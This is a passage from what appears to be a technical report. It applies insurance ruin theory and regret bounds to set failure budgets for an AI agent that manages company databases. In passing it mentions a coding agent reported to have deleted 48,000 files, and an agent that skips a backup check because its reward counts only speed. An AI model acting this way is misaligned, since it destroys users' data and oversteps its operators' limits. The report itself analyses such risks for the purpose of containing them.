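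The argument also assumes that an early failure prevents larger ones. If the company restores the first database and carries on as before, it suffers the small failure and later the large one too. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Obviously we should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that an early AI disaster might make later ones less likely. This is possible, but they also doubt that people would apply the lessons fast enough. A failure budget is useful because it requires the system to stop when B runs out, whether or not anyone has learned from the failures.

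Some measures reduce the damage as well as the chance of failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber can grab them as she falls. Railway's 48-hour undo for deletions is similar.

The argument is strongest against a company that expands its use of an agent because of a good record but keeps the same limit. Suppose moving from one database to 40 multiplies the cost of ruin by 40, to $800 million, but multiplies the yearly savings only by ten, to $2 million. The break-even probability then falls from 1% to 0.25% a year, and the old limit of 0.5% is twice what the benefits justify. The company should recalculate ε before each expansion, and expand only if the agent can meet the new limit.

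## Modelling the budget as an insurer's surplus

Once the company has chosen ε, it can calculate how large its failure budget, B, has to be. Insurers do a similar calculation when they decide how much capital they need to survive a run of claims. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced their standard model, now called the Cramér–Lundberg model, in 1903, and Harald Cramér took it up again in the 1930s.

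### The running account

The account starts at B, gains income at a constant rate c, and loses a random amount at each failure. After time t it holds

U(t) = B + ct − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N)

where N is the number of failures so far and the Ys are their costs. Failures arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ, which means that a failure is equally likely in every hour, however recently the last one happened. The costs all come from one distribution, and they are independent of one another and of the timing.

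For the database agent, we can keep the account in hours of repair work:

| Part of the model | For an insurer | For the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget, B | Capital | Repair hours held in reserve |
| Income, c | Premiums | 720 repair hours a year |
| Failure rate, λ | Claims per year | 1,200 failures a year |
| Loss, Y | Size of a claim | Half an hour of repair on average |
| Ruin | Insolvency | The account is empty and the agent must stop |

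Eventual ruin is certain unless income exceeds the expected loss, λE[Y] (Cohen and Young, 2019, *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model*). Cohen and Young write income as c = (1 + θ)λE[Y], where θ is the safety margin. The agent's expected loss is 600 hours a year, so an income of 720 hours gives θ = 0.2.

No starting budget can make up for too little income. *Ruin problems for risk processes with dependent phase-type claims* (2020) gives an example in which ruin is certain for every income below a threshold, however much capital the account starts with. Above the threshold, even an account that starts empty (B = 0) can avoid ruin. Its ruin probability is 1/(1 + θ), or 83% for the database agent, so one such account in six would never be ruined.

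### Deriving Lundberg's bound

Lundberg found a simple upper limit on the ruin probability. It is easiest to derive from a result about gambling that Jean Ville proved in 1939.

A gambler starts with 1 unit of money, can't borrow, and plays only games that are fair or worse. The gambler's wealth is then a non-negative supermartingale, meaning that it never falls below zero and its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most its present value. Ville's inequality, which Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, guarantees that the chance of this wealth ever reaching a level α is at most 1/α. This is because, if the gambler stops on reaching α, the expected final wealth is at least α times the chance of getting there, and it can't exceed the initial 1 unit.

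To apply this to the account, we need a quantity that behaves like the gambler's wealth and becomes large when the account runs out.

1. The account only rises between failures. Ruin can therefore happen only when a loss arrives, as *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* notes, and it is enough to check the account at each failure.
2. Let Xₙ = Yₙ − cWₙ, where Wₙ is the waiting time before failure n. This is the cost of the failure minus the income earned since the previous one. Ruin happens when X₁ + … + Xₙ reaches B.
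3. Find the positive number R for which E[exp(RX)] = 1. With Poisson failures, this is the same as solving λ(E[exp(RY)] − 1) = cR. The solution, R, is the adjustment coefficient.
4. Let Mₙ = exp(R(X₁ + … + Xₙ)). It starts at 1 and can't be negative, and each failure multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1. It therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who plays fair games.
5. When the account runs out, Mₙ reaches exp(RB) or more. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/exp(RB).

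This gives Lundberg's bound:

P(ruin) ≤ exp(−RB)

The bound covers all future time, so it also covers any shorter period the company has chosen for ε.

### Budgets for light-tailed losses

Measuring losses in units of the mean loss, here half an hour, simplifies the formulas. If the losses are exponential, so that the chance of a loss larger than x is exp(−x), then E[exp(RY)] = 1/(1 − R), and the equation in the third step gives R = θ/(1 + θ). With θ = 0.2, R is 1/6. On average, each loss multiplies M by 1.2 and the income before it multiplies M by 1/1.2, so the two cancel.

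For a ruin probability of 0.5%, the bound requires exp(−B/6) = 0.005, which gives B = 31.8. Exponential losses also have an exact formula, which Cohen and Young give:

P(ruin) = exp(−θB/(1 + θ)) / (1 + θ)

This gives B = 30.7, or about 15 hours of repair work. The bound is slightly too cautious because it relies on Ville's inequality, which allows for an account that lands exactly on zero, whereas the last loss usually takes the account below zero, by one mean loss on average. Ramdas and colleagues say that people often treat this overshoot as a second-order effect, and here it adds only one mean loss to the budget.

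The safety margin affects the budget much more. If the company cuts the income from 720 hours a year to 630, θ falls to 0.05, R falls to 1/21, and the exact budget rises to about 110 mean losses, or 55 hours. The company might like this trade, since it saves 90 hours every year and adds only 40 hours to the reserve, once. But with the thinner margin, ruin is certain in the long run if the agent fails 5% more often than expected.

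Some approximations are less safe than Lundberg's bound. A common one replaces the sudden losses with a smooth random process that has the same mean and variance. In this example, the estimated ruin probability is then exp(−0.2B), which gives a budget of 26.5. The true ruin probability with that budget is 1%, twice the limit.

With these losses, a limit that covers only one year needs nearly as large a budget as one that covers all time. If the account runs out at all, it typically does so within the first few months, after about 160 failures on average. By the end of the year, surplus income has usually built up the account enough that it is very unlikely to run out later.

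### Why heavy tails need a much larger budget

Exponentially distributed losses are rarely many times larger than the mean. A loss of more than 10 times the mean happens about once in 22,000 failures, and one of more than 20 times about once in 485 million. But a database agent's failure, which usually causes half an hour of work, may occasionally cause a month of it.

*Efficient Simulation and Conditional Functional Limit Theorems for Ruinous Heavy-tailed Random Walks* (2010) defines a loss as heavy-tailed if E[exp(rY)] is infinite for every positive r. For such losses the equation for R has no solution, so Lundberg's bound doesn't exist.

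For example, losses could follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of a loss larger than x is 1/(1 + x)². The mean is still 1, but about one failure in 10,000 now causes a loss of more than 100 times the mean. At 1,200 failures a year, that happens about once every eight and a half years.

With heavy tails, a large account usually runs out because of a single enormous loss, while all the other losses are ordinary. This suggests a simple way to estimate the ruin probability. After n failures the account holds about B + θn, so the chance that the next loss exhausts it is about 1/(1 + B + θn)². Adding this up over all future failures gives

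P(ruin) ≈ 1/(θ(1 + B))

With θ = 0.2, this is 5/(1 + B), so a ruin probability of 0.5% requires a budget of about 1,000 mean losses. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) gives a more general version in a model of insurance claims over long-lasting industrial chemicals, where one claim can lead to others.

The approximation somewhat underestimates the probability of ruin. *Approximation of Ruin Probabilities via Erlangized Scale Mixtures* (2017) lists exact values for the same Pareto distribution with a margin of about 5%. With a budget of 1,000, the exact ruin probability is 2.45%, while the approximation gives 1.9%. For the database agent, which has a 20% margin, the exact budget is about 1,060 mean losses, or 530 hours, compared with 15 hours for exponential losses with the same mean.

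A bigger budget also helps much less with Pareto losses than with exponential ones. Each increase of 14 times the mean loss cuts the ruin probability tenfold when losses are exponential. With Pareto losses, the same cut requires roughly ten times the budget, or about 5,000 hours for the database agent.

Limiting the size of the losses is usually better. Suppose the company splits its data and restricts permissions so that no single failure can take more than 25 hours (50 mean losses) to repair. Then R exists again, at about 0.047, and Lundberg's bound gives a budget of about 112 mean losses, or 56 hours. The agent fails as often as before, but the company needs only about a tenth of the reserve.

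The period also matters more than it did for exponential losses, because an enormous loss can come in any year, even without a bad start. If the 0.5% limit covers only the first year, the approximation gives about 380 mean losses instead of 1,000.

### Which kind of tail AI agents have

Nobody has enough data to say how often AI agents will cause losses or how large those losses will be. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that documented losses in neighbouring fields range from small customer disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems, but declines to estimate claim rates for AI agents from these records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that agents' losses could become heavy-tailed if developers make little effort to control the worst cases, and that insurers would then need much larger reserves.

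Losses from cyber incidents may be heavier-tailed than those in the Pareto example. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations. They measured size by the number of victims, as a proxy for economic loss. An incident ten times as large was only five to seven times less likely. In the Pareto example, each tenfold increase makes a large loss about 100 times less likely.

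If that pattern continued without limit, the mean loss would be infinite. No income could exceed it, so every budget would eventually run out. In practice the size of the economy limits the losses, but the mean depends heavily on where that limit lies. If a loss ten times as large is about a sixth as likely, raising the limit from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the smallest loss makes the mean more than five times as large.

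Each of these incidents hit many companies at once, so they are better evidence about a supplier whose agents work for thousands of customers than about one company's database. Such a supplier should probably assume a heavy tail until it has a good reason not to.

### What counts as income

An insurer can use last year's premiums to pay this year's claims. The equivalent of premiums for an AI system is less obvious, and a company that counts the wrong thing as income will set its budget far too low.

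Repair capacity does offset damage, because each hour an administrator works undoes an hour's worth of it. But in the model, unused income also accumulates, and working hours can't be saved up. An administrator who has a quiet March can't do November's repairs in advance. The account therefore can't rise above its starting level, and it measures how large a repair backlog the company can tolerate.

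With exponential losses, θ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 31 mean losses, ruin becomes certain in the long run. It takes just under five years on average, and its probability in the first year is about 18% rather than 0.5%. To get back to 0.5% a year, the company needs a ceiling of about 53 mean losses, or 26 hours, and it still faces that risk every year. It could avoid the problem by saving money for contractors instead, since money does accumulate.

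Income can also fluctuate, for example when administrators fall ill. *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021) adds continuous random noise to the account, which lowers R. If the noise has the same variance as the losses, R falls from 0.167 to 0.095, and the budget given by Lundberg's bound rises from 32 to 56 mean losses.

Restored trust is a weaker candidate. Customers may forgive an error after six months without another, so trust does seem to recover with time. But they may also all leave after a single bad failure, which would reduce both the account and its future income. The model cannot represent this because it keeps c constant.

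The agent's benefits often don't offset the harm at all. If the agent saves the company $200,000 a year, the company can set some aside to pay for repairs, but the money can't bring back a customer's only copy of a document, and the customer may have received none of the savings. The budget for harms like this therefore has no income, however useful the agent is.

Without income, the account only falls, so ruin is certain as long as failures continue. At 1,200 failures a year, a budget of 31 mean losses lasts about ten days and a budget of 1,000 lasts about ten months. A company can use such a budget for a fixed period. If losses are exponentially distributed, it needs a budget of about 1,330 mean losses, or 665 hours, to keep the chance of running out within a year to 0.5%. When it renews the budget the following year, it accepts a second year of harm.

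For AI agents that change databases or make payments, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a reserve that receives no income. Software prices each risky action before the agent carries it out, and allows the action only if the remaining reserve covers the price. Otherwise, the software substitutes something safer, such as recording a proposed deletion without performing it. In a trial with three language models and a live database, this prevented losses when the reserve was small by blocking many of the actions. A company that wants an agent to do more therefore has to reserve more.

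### Losses that no budget can cover

Some losses are larger than any possible reserve. Chen writes, for example, that unilaterally reversing a commitment to an outside party "cannot be priced at any budget". The same is true of everything in the irreversible class.

Let q be the irreversible fraction, the chance that a given failure is irreversible. Over n failures, the probability of ruin is then at least

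1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

whatever the size of B. If q is one in 100,000, the database agent's 1,200 failures a year carry a 1.2% chance of an irreversible loss. The company could hold 30 hours in reserve or 30,000, and the figure would still be 1.2%.

The company therefore has to divide ε between the two kinds of ruin. For example, it could allow 0.4% a year for irreversible failures and 0.1% for running out of repair hours. With 1,200 failures a year, q then has to be at most one in 300,000. If losses are exponential and unused income accumulates, the account has to hold about 40 times the mean loss instead of 31. The difference amounts to less than five hours of work, so the company can leave most of ε for irreversible failures, which are much harder to prevent.

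### Where a learning system breaks the assumptions

The surplus model assumes a constant failure rate. A learning agent's rate should fall as it improves, but it can rise suddenly when the company gives the agent new tasks or replaces its underlying model. An increase from 1,200 failures a year to 1,440 would eliminate the 20% margin, because the expected loss would then equal the income.

An error of this size is easy to miss in early data. After the first 100 failures, which take about a month, an estimate of the expected loss has a standard error of about 14% even if the losses are exponential. A margin estimated at 20% could therefore be zero.

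The model also assumes that failures don't cause one another. *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath, 2026) lets each claim raise the rate of further claims for a while. If each failure directly triggers m others on average, the income has to exceed the basic expected loss divided by 1 − m. Suppose the database agent has 1,200 failures a year that start on their own, and one in six failures, including triggered ones, directly triggers another. The total is then 1,440 a year, which again uses up the whole margin and makes ruin certain.

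Clustered failures are dangerous even when the average yearly loss stays the same. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a coding agent that allegedly did that, and it would be strange to count those deletions as 48,000 independent accidents. If the database agent's failures come in bursts that are a tenth as frequent but do ten times as much damage, the average yearly loss is unchanged, but the required budget rises from 31 to 307 times the original mean loss.

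A single cause can also lead to failures for many users. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers a malicious instruction that spreads from one AI tool to another and raises costs for all of a provider's customers at once. Actuaries have methods for modelling such shared shocks, but they have no data on past losses from AI catastrophes to fit the models to. The paper recommends using data from events like cloud outages instead.

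Lundberg's bound can still hold despite some of these problems, because Ville's inequality doesn't require independence. It holds as long as each failure multiplies M by a factor that averages at most 1, given everything that happened before. *Lundberg-type inequalities for non-homogeneous risk models* (2020) proves similar bounds for risks that change over time. The company can therefore calculate R from the highest failure rate it considers possible instead of the average rate. If it is confident that the rate will never exceed 1,370 a year, an income of 720 hours still leaves a margin of 5%, and a budget of about 111 mean losses is enough if losses are exponentially distributed.

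Protecting against a wrong guess about the tail is much harder. In the Pareto example, the budget of about 1,000 mean losses depends on how often a loss exceeds 1,000, which happens once in a million failures. At 1,200 failures a year, the company would wait over 800 years on average to see one, so it can't learn from its own records whether such losses are ten times more common than it assumed. It can, however, test whether its permissions and backups stop a single failure from causing a loss of more than 25 hours, and it should do so before relying on any budget calculated from past losses.

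## What a regret bound says about the probability of ruin

Suppose a supplier guarantees that the database agent's expected regret over 1,000,000 tasks is at most √T, or 1,000 failures, and the company has set its limit ε at 0.5% a year. The company can't tell from the guarantee alone whether the agent meets that limit. But if it can bound both the number of violations and the chance that each one is irreversible, it can calculate an upper bound on the probability of ruin.

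### Why low regret does not rule out ruin

A bound on expected regret limits an average over everything that could happen in the year. The same guarantee is met by an agent that reliably has 1,000 more failures than the reference policy and by one that has a 0.1% chance of failing all of its tasks but otherwise matches the reference. *Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization* (2012) warns that performance with only an average guarantee "may have enormous fluctuations around its mean".

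A guarantee that holds with high probability has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't limit regret in the remaining cases. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) describes an algorithm that picks the wrong action forever with probability δ, and the right action forever otherwise. If δ is 0.5% and each wrong choice causes one failure, the algorithm has no regret with probability 99.5%, but its expected regret over a million tasks is 5,000. So a company can't substitute one kind of guarantee for the other.

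Even when a bound on the year's total regret holds with certainty, the agent can fall far behind the reference during the year. Suppose it does worse than the reference by 1 on each of the first 500,000 tasks, then better by 1 on each of the last 500,000. Its final regret is zero, but halfway through the year it is 500,000 behind, which is T/2. A budget of 1,000 would have run out after 1,000 tasks.

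Some theorems do exclude this. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) proves that, with probability 1 − δ, regret stays below a slowly growing limit at all times simultaneously. A bound that holds with the same probability at each time separately is weaker. If it fails with probability 0.5% at each of 12 month-ends, the chance that it fails at least once could be as high as 6%.

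A system can have low total regret even if there is no limit on how bad its worst moment can be. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) studies a controller that must hold a number near zero. At each step, the number is multiplied by a fixed factor the controller doesn't know, and an adversary pushes it by up to 1. One controller tests the system with increasingly large pushes at increasingly rare times, for example at steps 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and then not again for about four billion steps. Each test adds at most three mistakes, which are steps where the number is too far from zero. Regret, counted in mistakes, therefore grows only like log log T over T steps, but because the pushes keep growing, there is no limit on how far the number can stray.

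Ho also finds the controller with the smallest possible worst excursion, but its regret can be very large. If the unknown factor lies between −9 and 9, an adversary can keep the number at a distance of 0.1 from zero forever without giving the controller any useful information. Over a million steps, the distances add up to a regret of about 100,000. When Ho measures both controllers by distance from zero, the one with unlimited excursions can have regret of only order √T, so anyone choosing between them by regret would pick the dangerous one.

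As in the T/2 example, good tasks can offset bad ones when the total tracks a safety limit. Suppose the agent's average cost per task alternates between 0.1 above its limit and 0.1 below it. The running total of these differences never exceeds 0.1, but the agent breaks the limit on half its tasks. Adding up only the amounts above the limit gives 50,000 over the year. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, use a similar example to argue for counting only the breaches. They tested an algorithm designed for this on a simulated drone and a simulated building, and its total violation was six to nine times lower than that of algorithms that let good rounds offset bad ones.

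An agent can even lower its regret by breaking the limit. If the reward counts only speed, an agent that skips the check for a recent backup earns more than a careful reference policy. Pandit and colleagues note that algorithms can keep regret small by using high-reward policies that aren't allowed. A regret bound therefore limits violations only if the reward penalises them enough.

Most regret theory also assumes a limit on how large any single loss can be. Suppose the company scores every task from 0 to 1. Destroying the database then scores 0, the same as failing to build an index, so a regret of 1,000 could include a destroyed database. If the company scores each loss at its true size, the usual theorems may not apply. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that either acts or does nothing. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible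 loss grows as situations become less familiar. They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a single careless attempt on the first round can make expected regret infinite, and many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once.

One company's losses can't be infinite, so I wouldn't apply the theorem literally to a database. But as with the low-stakes bound, a single enormous possible loss can still make a guarantee useless.

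Finally, the reference policy may itself be too risky. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study a learner that must stop as soon as its budget runs out. They show that the action with the highest average reward may not be the one most likely to survive. For example, suppose the learner starts with a budget of 3 and has two actions:

| Action | Chance of gaining 1 | Chance of losing 1 | Average reward | Chance of eventual ruin |
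|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 6.4% |
| Cautious | 10% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.1% |

Ordinary regret compares an agent's performance with that of the bold action, so an agent with zero regret has a 6.4% chance of ruin. Riou and colleagues point out that if every available action eventually leads to ruin, so does every policy, and no learning algorithm can prevent it.

The company can avoid some of these problems by measuring regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, as Plaut and colleagues do. The agent's risk is then the mentor's risk plus the regret. If the mentor has a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe in the year and the regret is at most 0.1 percentage points, the agent's risk is at most 0.5%. But an agent with a very risky mentor will also have low regret, because it can't do much worse than a mentor who is almost certain to fail.

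### Three conversions that hold

The company can avoid both cancellation and bad timing by counting violations, V_T, because later good behaviour can't reduce the count. If the supplier's regret bound counts failures, the company must first add back the reference policy's failures, as it did when it raised 1,000 to 1,200. The calculations below start from a total of 1,000 violations.

The conversions below are original derivations from elementary probability, except for Markov's inequality, which is a standard result. They are short enough for a company to check before relying on them.

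**From a high-probability bound to a budget.** Suppose the agent has at most C violations in T tasks with probability at least 1 − δ. If the count is within C at the end, it was within C all along. So for any budget B of at least C,

P(the agent ever exceeds B) ≤ δ

If the agent must stop when the account reaches exactly zero, B must be one violation larger than C. If violations differ in cost, the company needs a bound on their total cost instead of their number. Any income only makes the account safer.

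The guarantee must bound a total that can't go down. *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017) proves a bound of order √T log T log(1/λ) that holds with probability 1 − λ. Reducing λ from 10% to 0.1% only triples this bound, but good rounds can cancel bad ones in its total, so it doesn't fit this conversion. Pandit and colleagues prove a bound that holds with high probability and doesn't allow cancellation between rounds. But it adds up the size of each breach, so a total of 1,000 could come from 10,000 breaches of 0.1 each. It also uses a policy's expected cost, which can be within the limit even when some individual actions exceed it.

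**From an average to a budget.** If the supplier gives only an average, the company can use Markov's inequality:

P(V_T ≥ B) ≤ E[V_T]/B

This holds because if the count reached B with probability p, those cases alone would contribute at least pB to the average. With 1,000 expected violations and a limit of 0.5% on p, B has to be 200,000, or a fifth of all the agent's tasks. If violations were rare and independent, a budget of 1,100 would be enough.

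Markov's inequality gives so loose a bound because it has to hold even for an agent that has 200,000 violations with probability 0.5% and none otherwise. The company could reduce the budget greatly if it knew how much the number of violations tends to vary around its average. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) uses the inequality for one part of its bound on violations. That part grows like 1/δ, so reducing δ from 10% to 0.1% makes it 100 times larger.

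No budget protects the company against an irreversible violation, so it needs a different calculation for that risk. Suppose each violation has at most a probability q of being irreversible, whatever has happened before.

1. Let p_t be the chance of a violation at task t. Added up over all tasks, these chances give E[V_T].
2. The chance that task t causes an irreversible violation is at most q × p_t.
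3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Adding up over all tasks gives

P(catastrophe) ≤ q × E[V_T]

The violations don't have to be independent, so it doesn't matter if they come in bursts. But q has to cover the most dangerous circumstances the agent can get into. If one violation in a million is irreversible on ordinary tables and one in 1,000 in the billing system, the company has to set q to one in 1,000 or keep the agent out of the billing system.

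For ε = 0.5%, the largest q the company can accept is 0.005 divided by the expected number of violations:

| How violations grow | Expected in 1,000,000 tasks | Highest q | Expected in 100,000,000 tasks | Highest q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 1,000 | 5 in a million | 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| log T | 14 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 18 | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| Constant | 10 | 5 in 10,000 | 10 | 5 in 10,000 |

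In each case the 0.5% covers the whole run, which is a hundred years of work in the last two columns. With √T growth, q has to be about 70 times smaller in the first year than with log T growth. Bounds of order √T are common in theory, so a company that relies on one needs extremely good backups and permissions. Some algorithms keep total violations constant or avoid them, but they typically need to know a safe action in advance.

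The table ignores constant factors. If the true bound is 50√T, the expected number in the first year can be as high as 50,000, and q has to be at most one in 10 million. The company can't use a supplier's bound without knowing the constant.

The conversion is almost exact when the risk is small. For the 1,200 failures considered earlier and a q of one in 100,000, it overstates the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points if the failures are independent.

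If the supplier offers a high-probability bound instead of an average, the company shouldn't simply replace E[V_T] with C. The algorithm that Dann and colleagues describe shows why, since its average can be far above its usual count. A catastrophe requires either more than C violations or an irreversible one among the first C, so

P(catastrophe) ≤ δ + qC

For example, if the agent stays within 1,000 violations with probability 99.75% and q is 2.5 in a million, the risk is at most 0.25% + 0.25% = 0.5%.

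The company can also enforce C with software that stops the agent after its 1,000th violation. Then δ is zero and the risk is at most 1,000q, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. This bound holds only if the software detects every violation before the agent can commit another. I would trust such a stop more than most theorems about learning, because the company can test it by causing violations on purpose.

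### When ruin becomes certain

Conversely, suppose the agent never stops committing violations, and each one has at least a fixed probability q₀ > 0 of being irreversible. Then ruin is certain in the long run, however slowly the violations accumulate.

To see why, consider the agent's chance of getting through its violations one by one. It survives the first with probability at most 1 − q₀. If it survives the first, it survives the second with probability at most 1 − q₀, and so on. Therefore

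P(no catastrophe in n violations) ≤ (1 − q₀)ⁿ ≤ exp(−q₀n)

The right-hand side goes to zero as n grows. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) uses the same calculation to show that a search with some minimum chance of success on every trial will eventually succeed, even if the trials are not independent.

The violations must actually continue, and growth in their expected number doesn't prove that they do. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of committing violations forever and otherwise never commits any. Its expected number of violations grows in proportion to T, but its probability of ruin can't exceed 1%.

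Dann and colleagues prove that a learner with sublinear expected regret on every problem with two actions has to try both actions infinitely often, which is why a good learner would keep committing violations. Suppose an agent has a command that works 55% of the time and a newer one that works 50% of the time. If it tries the newer command ten times, sees that it does no better, and never uses it again, it can't have sublinear expected regret on every such problem.

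Now suppose the newer command actually works 60% of the time. It could still do badly in ten trials. The two situations are so similar that the agent would give up on the better command with probability at least 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it did, it would lose an average of 0.05 successes per task forever. Its expected regret over a million tasks would therefore be over 5,000 and keep growing in proportion to T. To avoid this, the agent has to keep retrying a command that looks worse, in case the early results were bad luck.

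If each use of the worse command also has a chance of at least q₀ of destroying something permanently, the agent will eventually do so. Combining the theorem with the calculation above is again original to this report. Cohen and colleagues use a related argument to reach their result about the destroyed or incapacitated agent.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If q₀ is one in 1,000, the probability of ruin passes 99% after about 4,600 violations. The database agent reaches that number in 21 years if violations grow like √T. If they grow like log T, reaching it takes a number of tasks that is about 2,000 digits long. The converse therefore matters in practice for √T growth with poor backups, but it is mostly a mathematical curiosity for log T growth.

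The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that accepts a small chance of settling on the wrong action. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses elimination algorithms, which permanently drop an action once the data indicate it is worse. If there is a clear gap between the best action and the rest, total regret stays below a constant with probability 1 − δ, however long the agent runs. But expected regret can't stay sublinear at all times, because the algorithm never corrects a wrong elimination.

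This is a good trade for the database company, because an agent that wrongly drops a faster way of building indexes works a little more slowly, while one that keeps retrying a destructive command may lose the database. Optimistic algorithms often keep retrying. Dann and colleagues explain that in several well-known ones, the allowance for uncertainty about an unused action keeps growing with time, so the algorithm tries every action again and again.

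### The hazards must have a finite sum

The number of violations and q both affect ruin through the hazard, h_t. Let H be the sum of the hazards over the whole period. Then

1 − exp(−H) ≤ P(ruin) ≤ H

The upper limit comes from adding up the chances of a catastrophe at each task, since each chance is at most the hazard h_t there. The lower limit comes from multiplying the chances of survival, 1 − h_t, each of which is at most exp(−h_t).

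For small risks, the two limits are nearly equal. If the probability of ruin must be at most 0.5%, a total hazard of up to 0.5% is always acceptable, and one above 0.5013% never is. The company can therefore treat ε as a cap on the total hazard the agent accumulates over time.

The agent has a positive chance of never being ruined if and only if H is finite and no hazard is 1. If H is infinite, the lower limit implies that ruin is certain. If H is finite, the hazards from some task onwards add up to less than 1, so an agent that reaches that task has a positive chance of surviving forever. The agent has a positive chance of reaching that task because only finitely many hazards come before it and none of them is 1.

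A hazard that falls towards zero can still add up without limit over many tasks. If violations grow as √T, the chance of a violation at task t is about 1/(2√t), which goes to zero, but for a fixed q the hazards add up to about q√T. If violations grow as log T, the hazards add up to about q log T, which also has no limit. The sum stays finite if the number of violations is constant. Plaut and colleagues demand subconstant regret, which is stricter still.

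A guarantee on each separate decision may not help either. Liu and colleagues want the worst possible shortfall at task t to shrink steadily, so that the learner can't suddenly return to a terrible policy late in the run. But they prove that no algorithm can guarantee that it shrinks faster than order 1/√t on every problem, and shortfalls of that size also add up to infinity. A gap between the best action and the others does help. If every wrong action is worse by at least 0.01, the agent can't choose one once its guaranteed shortfall is below 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about 10,000 tasks.

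The sum is then finite but may still be too large. If all 10,000 tasks were violations, the company would need q to be at most 5 in 10 million to keep the risk within 0.5%, before allowing for the chance δ that the guarantee fails.

The company can also make the sum finite by reducing q fast enough over time. Suppose the agent has 1,000 violations every year and q starts at 2.5 in a million, so the hazard in the first year is 0.25%. If the company halves q every year by improving its backups and permissions, the total hazard over all time is 0.5%. If it instead reduces q to half its original value in the second year, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the total passes 0.5% in the fourth year and has no upper limit.

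If q halves every year, the agent's probability of ruin never exceeds 0.5%, even though it never learns to avoid violations and its regret can grow in proportion to T. An agent whose violations grow only like √T, but whose q stays fixed at the same 2.5 in a million, reaches a 0.5% probability of ruin in four years, after 2,000 violations.

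## How far regret can exceed its average

Markov's inequality turned an average of 1,000 violations into a budget of 200,000 because it has to allow for an agent that nearly always does well and occasionally does terribly. Fan and Glynn (2023) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that the algorithms with the lowest average regret behave this way.

Their setting is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions. Each action gives a random reward from its own unknown distribution, and the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose.

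On any fixed bandit problem, the lowest average regret that a generally competent algorithm can achieve grows as log T. Suppose the database agent can archive a table in two ways. One is 0.1 minutes faster on average, and the time for either method follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute. Over a million tasks, the lowest average regret is about 276 minutes, compared with 100,000 minutes if the agent always used the slower method.

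Fan and Glynn show that for algorithms that achieve this lowest average, including well-known ones such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling,

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

This holds for x up to a constant fraction of T, and for most continuous reward distributions. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the logarithms of the two sides approaches 1. The theorem therefore gives the rate at which the probability falls, but not the probability itself, because it ignores constants and powers of log T. In the archiving example, Markov's inequality limits the chance of losing all 100,000 minutes to about 0.28%. The true chance may be much lower, but as T grows it can't fall much faster than Markov's limit does.

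### An unlucky start

Large regret usually begins when the best action does badly in its first few trials. The agent then rarely uses that action, so it collects little data to correct the mistake and loses a little on almost every task.

Fan and Glynn calculate how likely this is using change of measure, which compares the real world with an imaginary one. Suppose the slower method scores 0 on average and the faster one 0.1. Let d(a, b) be the average evidence from one trial against the theory that a method's average is b, when its average is actually a. For these bell curves, d(a, b) = (a − b)²/2.

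1. Imagine a world in which the faster method is actually terrible, with an average score of m, below 0.
2. In that world, a good algorithm soon gives up on it, after about n = log T / d(m, 0) trials. If m is −1, that is 28 trials in a million tasks.
3. If those n trials go equally badly in the real world, the agent gives up there too. The probability of this is about exp(−n × d(m, 0.1)).
4. Substituting for n gives a probability of about T to the power −d(m, 0.1)/d(m, 0).

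The exponent is −1.21 for m = −1 and −1.04 for m = −5, where one or two awful trials are enough. It approaches −1 as m falls, and Markov's inequality rules out a heavier tail, so the probability of losing a constant fraction of T is roughly 1/T.

The opposite mistake, in which the slower method looks too good, is far less likely. The agent measures that method every time it uses it, so the mistake could last only if most of the year's results were lucky. Fan and Glynn also prove that when regret is large, the inferior action's results look normal, so a company that only checks whether the method in use performs as expected will find nothing wrong.

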